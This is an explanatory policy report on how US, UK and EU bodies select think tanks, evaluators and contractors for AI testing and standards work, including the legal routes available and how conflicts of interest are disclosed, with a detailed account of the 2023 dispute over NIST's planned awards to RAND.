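# How governments choose think tanks and other outside organisations for AI research, and how conflicts of interest are disclosed

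## Why governments use outside research organisations for AI work

Governments that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems or write standards for them do some of the work themselves and share the rest with outside organisations. These include think tanks, which research public policy and try to inform it; evaluators, which test AI models for capabilities or risks; universities; and consultancies. In this report, a partner is any outside organisation that does research, testing or standards work with or for a government body, paid or unpaid. The official who picks a partner must choose a legal form for the arrangement, set selection criteria, ask where the partner's money comes from, decide what to do about ties that might bias its judgement, and decide how much of this to make public.

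Any government that buys research faces these tasks. They are harder in AI because a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models and decide who may examine them closely. Many outside experts once worked at these companies, and some of the money for outside research comes from people who have invested in them.

### The government bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the trade publication MeriTalk traces to an executive order by President Biden. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". President Trump signed an order on 29 September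 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name used in a document usually depends on its date.

The centre's tasks changed little when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them in almost the same words that the Commerce Department used in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry write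 voluntary standards. Its place in government has shifted, however. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the White House had begun to have the centre's officials report informally to one of its offices, and that the centre had no permanent director.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported at the time that the institute would work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory, and would set up a team on criminal misuse. The institute says it tests leading models before and after their release, advises ministers and allied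 governments, and funds outside research.

Neither the American centre, CAISI, nor the British institute can compel a developer to do anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in an outlet that covers AI policy, says no agency or company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, though the article says it has more influence across its own government.

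The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, those able to do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts' requests for access can therefore have legal force, whereas outside partners of the US and UK governments rely on the developer's consent.

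### Why they go outside

Limited funding is part of the reason, at least in the United States. Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the figure nearer $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has £66 million a year. The different counts explain why the Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has "almost six times" as much as the American one. The gap may widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI a further £120 million in October.

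Congress has considered doing more. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet know the right amount. The bill also capped the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, Roll Call reported. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap but withdrew that amendment too. Such a cap would give the centre a reason to use specialists from outside organisations.

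UK AISI has far more money but also uses outside organisations. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its total workforce is over three times the size of the American centre's by Transformer's count, but it still puts more than £15 million into grants and works with many external teams. A bigger budget does not end the need for partners, because people are still in short supply, and may simply pay for more partnerships.

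The range of work makes that shortage worse. By December 2025 the American centre had seventeen assignments under the administration's AI Action Plan, from security research to measuring political bias in foreign models. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* called for software engineers, cyber experts, biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists, and offered guest-researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits as well as ordinary federal jobs.

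A general AI team lacks the expertise to test for every risk, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A software engineer can collect the model's answers, but it takes a biologist with laboratory experience to tell a correct protocol from one that only looks correct, and to know which steps stop amateurs in practice. The test may also need an uplift study, which compares how far one group gets with the model and another gets without it. That requires expertise in experimental design and, for some pathogens, secure facilities. Few people have both laboratory experience in biology and expertise in experimental design, along with a working knowledge of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

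Some of this knowledge exists elsewhere in government. The American centre leads a taskforce on national security testing that draws on the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. NIST reports that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. An official who needs a virologist may do well to ask these agencies first. They are less likely to have people who have spent years probing frontier models, who work mainly for developers, evaluators and a few universities.

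*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, argues that federal capacity is insufficient for the gravest risks and proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computers. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to the American centre. This count is a crude measure, because developers choose what goes into those documents, but it fits the difference in staff between the two bodies.

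### The kinds of partner and how they earn their money

RAND, in California, is the most important think tank in this field, and its largest customer is the US government. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a Quincy Institute study of fifty leading American think tanks, found that the US government had given them at least $1.49 billion since 2019, of which $1.4 billion went to RAND. Most others rely on donations from foundations, individuals, companies and foreign governments. US law does not require them to name their donors publicly, and 18 of the fifty named none. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank that says it opposes a militarised foreign policy, and it chose its funding categories to suit that aim. Its database covers foreign governments, the US government and large Pentagon contractors, but leaves out foundations, individual donors and most technology companies, which are the sources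 an official working on AI would most want to see.

Nonprofit evaluators are newer and smaller. METR, also in California, tests whether frontier models can carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own. It relies on donations and says it has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Other evaluators do charge the companies they assess.

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a research body with a special legal status that a nonprofit, university or company runs for a sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement. MITRE, a nonprofit that gets most of its income from sponsoring agencies, runs one on cybersecurity for NIST. RAND also runs several FFRDCs, so the categories overlap. An official dealing with RAND therefore needs to know which part of it is doing the work and who pays for that part.

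Universities draw on tuition, public funds, research grants, gifts and contracts with industry. Purdue University lists CAISI as a partner on its page *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. One laboratory there could hold a federal grant while another holds a contract from a developer, and the university would then have ties to both the government and the developer.

Consultancies such as Deloitte sell their time to both governments and companies. A firm may advise a ministry on AI policy in the same year it advises an AI developer or earns fees for installing a developer's products.

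A government can work with an outside organisation without paying it. CAISI's research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined is, according to NIST, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can share staff, facilities and data with its partner but cannot pay it. The partner has to get its funding elsewhere, so it matters more who its other funders are.

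### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a partner's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would suspect of doing so. For example, a government might ask an evaluator to test a developer's new model. If the developer also pays the evaluator for other work, the conflict is actual, because the tie bears on the current task. If the evaluator has no such contract but hopes to win one next year, the conflict is potential, and would become actual if the evaluator won the contract. If the evaluator's director left the developer five years ago and kept no shares, the conflict is perceived, because an outsider could reasonably suspect bias even though there may be none. None of the three terms implies misconduct, and a person with an actual conflict may still report honestly.

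An organisational conflict of interest comes from the organisation's own funding or other work. An institute that gets half its income from one donor cannot resolve such a conflict as easily as a researcher who owns shares, who can sell them or step aside from a project.

The main difficulty in AI is that the outside organisations that know the most also tend to depend on developers. To say anything firm about a frontier model, an evaluator usually needs information that the developer does not publish, such as how the model behaves without its safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), evaluators get this information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that angers a developer may fear losing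 future access. An organisation without access avoids that pressure but knows less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods when staff move to or from industry. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these contracts at first hand but would also gain from a larger market for audits.

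An organisation can depend on AI companies for goods as well as access. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in prepaid credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so for now the conflict of interest is potential. It would become actual if ministers asked the lab whether those companies' models were a biological risk.

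Donors raise a similar problem indirectly. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded a lot of independent research on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Ties between donors, think tanks and officials were an issue in the 2023 dispute over NIST's planned awards for AI safety research.

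That dispute and several later ones were also about effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose adherents try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider catastrophic risk from advanced AI one of the world's most urgent problems, and donors associated with the movement, including Coefficient Giving, have funded many of the organisations that study this risk.

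Hiring specialists instead of using outside partners does not remove these problems, because the specialists come from the same places. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which is a political objection to his tie to the company, not a finding that the tie would bias his work.

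### Two kinds of disclosure

People who call for "disclosure" may want a partner to tell the government about its funders, shareholdings, other clients and staff's connections, which officials need to know to choose a partner and set conditions. Or they may want the government to tell the public who the partner is, what it did, which ties it declared and what officials did about them, so that outsiders can judge whether the choice was sound.

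A partner may give officials a full account of its donors that is never made public, perhaps because it contains commercial secrets. A think tank may also publish its donor list on its website without any agency asking for it. In a small example of voluntary disclosure to readers, the Transformer article on CAISI mentions an idea from a director at Coefficient Giving and adds in brackets that Coefficient is the outlet's primary funder.

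Governments can also reduce what they tell the public. According to Transformer, in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press was still describing a halt in November. However, NIST's news list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and a draft guide to uplift studies, issued under the CAISSI name and open for comment until 22 February 2027. Either the halt was partial or it has since eased.

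## The 2023 dispute over NIST's planned awards and RAND

In late 2023 NIST planned to fund AI safety research by two outside groups without a competition, and members of Congress from both parties objected. One of the groups was reportedly RAND, which had just accepted large gifts from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. RAND's chief executive also belonged to a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The evidence that NIST handled the awards badly is much stronger than the evidence that money or ties biased RAND's research.

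### The planned awards

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST was to run. On 2 November NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency intended to make grants for AI safety research to two outside groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, described the conversation to Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). She said there was no apparent competition for the grants, and that NIST had published none of the public notices federal agencies normally use to invite applications.

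NIST held a public listening session about the institute on 17 November and briefed congressional staff on 11 December. Vaughan said NIST did not mention the planned grants on either occasion, and the lawmakers grew more worried.

On 14 December six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Lucas and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the letter. The Republican chairs and senior Democrats of two subcommittees also signed it.

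The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Politico then named RAND as one of them, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. Vaughan would not confirm or deny RAND's selection or identify the second group, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. RAND's selection is plausible but unconfirmed, and the policy specialist's employer may have had its own preferences about who should study AI risk for the government.

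The committee already knew RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had testified at its hearing on AI in June 2023. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) prepared for that hearing, he led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who testified at the same hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), later welcomed the lawmakers' letter. Chowdhury told Politico that some groups were presenting political views in scientific language to gain control over how people define "AI governance".

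### Complaints about process and about science

On process, the lawmakers complained that NIST had not been transparent and had not announced a competition. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would award grants and use its money. A public notice would have let other groups apply and made NIST write down what research it wanted and how it would judge applicants. US agencies can lawfully make some awards without competition, but they need a reason, and NIST does not seem to have given one publicly.

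The lawmakers criticised the scientific quality of AI safety research as a whole. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by subject experts, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Valerie Foushee's office. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions, and that good tests of trustworthiness for large language models could take years to develop. They wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported that they feared NIST would fund invalid evaluation methods, or work that outsiders could not check because of corporate secrecy.

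The lawmakers mentioned RAND only in a footnote, which cited a recent RAND report on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review, Politico reported. This is a fair point about how much weight to give the report, but a weak criticism of RAND in particular, because think tanks publish many reports without sending them to a journal. A paper can also be sound without peer review, and passing peer review doesn't guarantee that it is.

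The policy specialist who spoke to Politico made the scientific objection more sharply. The specialist said that the House Science Committee was devoted to measurement science, and that researchers who worry about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) fell short of it because they used no benchmarks, which are standard tests that let different people compare results. This was a reasonable objection to basing official standards on the research that existed in 2023, but it was less persuasive as a reason not to fund new research, since someone had to build the benchmarks and the lawmakers themselves thought that could take years.

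A competition would have dealt with the complaint about process but not the scientific one, because the winner could still be weak if all the applicants were. To settle the scientific complaint, NIST would have needed reviewers who could judge the methods and a requirement that grantees publish enough detail for others to check their results.

Foushee's office did not mention donors in its account of the letter. Politico brought the questions about RAND's funding and its links to effective altruism to the public. In February 2024, three of the signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked for more money for the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Their request makes it harder to dismiss the earlier letter as hostility to AI safety work.

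### NIST's reply and the fate of the awards

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST had told House staff on 2 November that it intended to work with RAND.

This reply does not contradict Vaughan, because an agency can intend to fund a group before it has formally decided to. NIST may also have changed its plan after the committee objected. If so, the letter had part of its intended effect within days, although the spokesperson promised only to explore a competition.

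NIST does not appear to have announced either award or, if it dropped them, to have publicly explained why. Lack of money may have been as much a reason as the letter. In written answers to the same committee, NIST (2024) said it had limited the grants it gave American universities in order to maintain a national database of software vulnerabilities. For fiscal 2025 the agency requested $50 million for AI, $41.7 million more than before, and most of that was for the institute.

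The institute's successor, CAISI, later paid an outside organisation for work on biological and chemical risk. In October 2025 the contractor Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks for what frontier models can do in biology and chemistry. The company holds a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms in advance so that the agency can order individual tasks, up to a total of $3 million. Although nothing connects this agreement with the 2023 plan, it shows that the government still wanted this kind of research under a president who had revoked Biden's order. The critics of 2023 had good grounds to question the methods, but the agreement makes it harder to argue that the subject interested only effective altruists and their donors.

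### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy made or recommended three gifts to RAND in 2023. It described the first, for work on technology policy, in its usual detail, giving the amount, the purpose and the name of the staff member who recommended it. The others appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do much of their giving. Good Ventures also lists later gifts in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

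| Date | Amount | Use that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund on emerging technology and security |
| May 2023 | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre; research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
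| July 2024 (month inferred from later gift pages) | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The seven gifts total $48.5 million. This is small compared with RAND's income from the US government, but Open Philanthropy gave each gift "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", or in similar words.

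The press and Congress used lower totals. Politico wrote in December 2023 that RAND had received "over $15 million" that year for AI and biosecurity. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later put the year's AI funding at $16 million, the sum of the April and October gifts cited in his footnotes. Politico was probably counting the same two gifts, although it said the money also covered biosecurity. Adding the separate biosecurity gift brings the 2023 total to $32.5 million, about twice either figure. Open Philanthropy at one time listed the biosecurity gift as $14 million, and may have later added $2.5 million or corrected a mistake.

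An older grant shows how unusual the terms were. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 to write a report for the state of Vermont on legalising marijuana. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, the state had found $20,000 and RAND's lead researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. The funder published its reasons and its doubts, including a remark that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. Anyone could identify the study it had funded and read it. The pages on the gifts of 2023 to 2025 are a few lines long and do not name the studies the research fund supported.

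Letting a think tank choose which projects to fund with a gift helps protect its independence, because the donor cannot easily order a particular study or withhold payment over an unwelcome finding. But these gifts depended heavily on the donor's trust in Matheny. Open Philanthropy said it made the April 2023 gift because his earlier work in government and at a Georgetown University research centre had impressed it. It then gave again every few months. A chief executive who values such gifts has some reason to keep the donor's good opinion, even if the donor never asks for anything.

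The funder said it wanted to help produce information policymakers need about emerging technology and security, and it thought RAND was well placed to do so. It also published the amounts of its gifts and their discretionary terms, which is more than many think-tank donors do. Once those pages were online, an official could have found the gifts without asking RAND.

### RAND and the executive order

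Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said that RAND had helped the White House draft it, according to a September 2024 letter to him from Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing an earlier Politico story, Cruz wrote that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. That section required NIST to develop safety standards and developers of powerful models to report on their training and testing.

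RAND has described its role in the order more modestly. According to Cruz, its spokesperson at first described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

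These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Researchers can respond to a White House request with draft text, and Matheny could have known of their work without doing it himself. Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's technology and security centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. But Alstott made them at a public hearing, and think tanks exist to give policymakers ideas they can adopt.

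If Politico's sources were right, RAND helped to write the instructions that gave NIST its AI safety work, and then stood to receive NIST money to do some of that work. An organisation in that position may have shaped the work to suit its own skills, or may know more than its rivals about what the agency wants. This would be an organisational conflict of interest whoever RAND's donors were. An open competition would have reduced this risk by giving other groups the same information and a chance to bid.

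### Cruz's letter and the trust seat

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election. Most of the letter concerned what he saw as a campaign by the Biden administration to censor speech, first on social media and then through AI rules. He accused RAND of helping. One of his examples was a June 2022 contract that the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND, without competition, to draw up a research agenda on misinformation.

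He asked RAND to explain its part in the executive order and to identify the people who had worked on it. He also asked which RAND staff had been paid by another organisation since January 2021, and which federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation RAND had received. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) adds that he requested a list of meetings. An agency could sensibly ask any partner several of these questions before signing an agreement.

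Some of his evidence about RAND's ties was wrong or out of date. He told Matheny "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and cited an announcement from a year earlier. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) had named Matheny among the trust's five initial members. The trust can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic expected it to choose a majority of the board within four years. Stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees.

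Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote. Anthropic later reported the departure on its company page and said he had left to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. The statement appears in the discussion under Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. People there who followed Anthropic's governance closely had missed the departure for months, so Cruz's mistake was easy to make. It also shows the risk to officials of relying on an old announcement for a person's current position.

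The correction does not settle the matter, because Matheny was a trustee in September 2023, when Anthropic published the list, and left in December. He was therefore a trustee when RAND staff helped with the executive order and when NIST told House staff of its plan. The order's rules on reporting and testing were aimed at companies like Anthropic. Anthropic described the trustees as "financially disinterested", so his tie to the company was one of responsibility rather than shareholding, but it would still have belonged on any declaration to NIST.

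Paul Christiano, another initial trustee, left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at NIST's institute. If both men had stayed on as trustees, the institute and a think tank that hoped to work for it would each have had a senior figure helping to oversee the same developer.

Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, as a link to OpenAI, though he acknowledged that she had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy did have close links to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND in April and October 2023, also sat on Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's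 *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

### The case for bias

Politico, which counted Matheny and Alstott among effective altruists, reported that many AI and biosecurity researchers thought the movement overemphasised catastrophic risk. Some suspected that its links to leading AI companies served to hold back competitors or distract regulators from harms AI was already causing. Politico also wrote that the gifts had drawn scrutiny inside RAND.

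Matheny's critics can point to a 2017 speech he gave to an effective altruism forum. Fox News reported that he described "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs that members of the movement should take, and said they could also influence government from outside as contractors and think-tank experts. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately placed people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson responded that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

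The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted people who shared his priorities in positions of influence, but it does little to show that RAND's research is unreliable. Donors tend to support people who already agree with them, so a think tank and its donor can share a view without the donor's money having influenced it. A critic would need more specific evidence to show bias, such as a finding that RAND softened or a project that it dropped to please a donor. Neither Politico's report on the awards nor Cruz's account of RAND's ties gives such an example.

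RAND told Fox that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it approaches AI. A March 2024 RAND newsletter offers some support for this. It described a panel of five RAND experts, one of whom worried about gradual damage to institutions and another about inequality. But a public panel is easy for an organisation to hold, and it does not show how RAND divided its research money between these concerns and catastrophic risk.

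NIST's conduct is easier to judge. Lucas's spokesperson gave dates for the notice to House staff and for both times NIST kept quiet, and NIST did not dispute them in its reply. The agency had planned to choose two partners without telling other possible applicants, and it left Congress to press for an explanation. It may have had good reasons to want RAND, which had long experience of government work and was already studying AI and biosecurity. But because NIST had not published any criteria, it could not show that those reasons had determined its choice.

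NIST's disclosure rules also had a gap. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NIST collect and review information from its American guest researchers about their other positions and research funding. NIST agreed to extend to them a form it already used for foreign guest researchers. The purpose was to protect research from foreign interference, and the form was for individuals, so it would not have covered gifts to a think tank. But if NIST had asked RAND's chief executive about his other positions in November 2023, his answer would have included his seat on Anthropic's trust.

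## Choosing the legal route: contract, grant, research agreement or unpaid partnership

The legal form of an arrangement affects who may receive money, whether other organisations can compete for it, and what outsiders can later learn about the arrangement. In 2023, NIST told House staff that it planned to make grants. If it had instead planned to award contracts without competition, US procurement rules would have required officials to justify this in writing and, in most cases, to publish the justification within 14 days of the award.

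### The routes open to a US agency

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for federal contracts. Part 35 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, which covers research, allows contracts only when the main purpose is to buy something for the government's direct benefit or use. When an agency mainly wants to support research for another public purpose, it should use a grant or a cooperative agreement, which is a grant where agency staff take a substantial part in the work.

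CAISSI needs a contract if it wants a laboratory to test one model and hand over the results, but a grant fits better if it wants universities to improve testing methods that anyone can use. Officials have some choice with much AI safety research, which falls between these cases because the government wants a benchmark for its own use and also hopes others will adopt it.

The FAR also covers task orders, which buy work under an existing contract, such as one with an FFRDC. It does not cover CRADAs or unpaid agreements. It also does not cover other transaction agreements, which are flexible deals that Congress lets certain agencies make, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work.

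| Route | Who may receive federal money | Competition | Public notice | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Any qualified supplier, including companies | Required unless a listed exception applies | Usually before the competition and after the award; reasons for most direct awards | FAR rules on organisational conflicts |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Mainly universities, nonprofits and public bodies; companies if the programme allows | Normal for research grants, with exceptions | Call for applications if competitive; award data afterwards | The agency's grant policy; recipients must disclose potential conflicts |
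| CRADA | No outside partner, though a partner may pay the laboratory | Not required; some preference for small and US-based firms | No general duty | Conduct rules for federal staff, plus the agreement's own terms |
| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agency's statute allows | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute and the agency | Mostly what the parties negotiate |
| Task order to an FFRDC | The organisation that runs the FFRDC | Usually none for the order itself | Usually none for the order itself | The FFRDC must be free of organisational conflicts and disclose its affairs to its sponsor |
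| Unpaid voluntary agreement | Nobody | Not required | No general duty | Only what the parties write in |

Some of these rules are about to change. The FAR Council has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025. In September 2026, the law firm Wiley reported that virtually all agencies already use the new text through temporary waivers (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). Wiley expected the last proposed rules by the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The White House budget office also proposed sweeping revisions to the grant rules in May, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

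One proposed change would make contracts slightly less visible. Agencies would still have to post awards on the federal contracting website, but they could choose whether to announce awards above $5.5 million in other ways, such as in a press release, and would not need to announce smaller ones, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). People who follow AI policy are more likely to read a press release than to search a contracting database.

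### CRADAs and unpaid agreements

Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with industry. The partner may pay the laboratory but cannot receive money from it. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions, and the laboratory can keep certain results of the joint work confidential for up to five years.

A CRADA suits work in which each side has something the other lacks, such as when a nonprofit has built a privacy tool and a government team wants to try it on real evaluations. The laboratory can sign without a competition, which saves months. NIST has also used CRADAs for members of its AI consortium, where a series of procurement contracts would have made little sense.

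Because a partner can pay the laboratory under a CRADA, the agreement can create a conflict of interest on the government's side. A developer might fund part of a testing project whose results will affect its own sales. Even when no money changes hands, the partner may gain early knowledge of how the government plans to test models, or the right to tell customers that it works with NIST. Its competitors could reasonably want the same benefits. An agency can deal with this by publishing an invitation and accepting every partner that meets stated conditions, although the law does not generally require such an invitation.

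Voluntary agreements need even less paperwork. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

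Keeping a model's weaknesses secret can be sensible, but it's harder to see why the government should hide which organisations test it or on what terms.

### What an FFRDC gets and gives up

Under the FAR section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government staff and facilities, and to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In AI, that could include a developer's unreleased model. In return, the FFRDC must work objectively in the public interest, have no organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. This duty does not extend to disclosure to the public.

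The sponsoring agreement sets out the FFRDC's mission, what happens to any leftover money, and how the two sides would end the relationship. It lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it. Some agencies include it in a larger contract, as the Energy Department does with its standard clause *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

The agreement must also bar the FFRDC from bidding against other organisations for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. Otherwise it could win contracts by using what it learned from the government or from rivals' confidential data. But *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the FAR section on these terms, does not require the ban to cover the parent organisation's other work, so MITRE or a university can run an FFRDC under strict limits while another of its divisions competes freely.

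In exchange for this closeness, the government accepts less competition. Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul* exempts a task order from a new competition if the original contract was open to all suitable suppliers for that kind of work, or if the written case for a direct award covered the order. One choice of supplier can also last for many years. NIST gave notice in April 2013 of its plan to create its own cybersecurity FFRDC, and chose MITRE to run it in September 2014. NIST announced that the contract began with three tasks worth about $29 million. MITRE (2024) reported a renewal that extends the contract to 2029.

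Each task given to an FFRDC must fit its mission or special competence. A sponsor must review its need for the centre and consider alternatives before renewing. Another agency that wants to use the FFRDC must document why it isn't turning to private industry. These checks depend on the sponsor's diligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* favours creating a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department, but acknowledges past concerns about how well agencies weigh alternatives at renewal and about FFRDCs drifting beyond their missions.

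The other drawback is that an FFRDC depends on its sponsor. Most of its money comes from the government, and the sponsor decides every few years whether the centre continues. Long agreements give researchers some security to deliver bad news, but they also make it hard for the centre to do without the sponsor.

### The proposal to use FFRDCs to test frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs national security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the tests and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to these models before anyone else gets them.

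Mingyan (Iris) Liu objected that this gives one official both jobs, with no outside check. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026), Liu proposed that the Defense Department hire federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to do the testing. The department would issue a task order, the developer would give the FFRDC access to the model, and researchers would run the classified tests on isolated computers. For each standard, they would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, or that they could not tell. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

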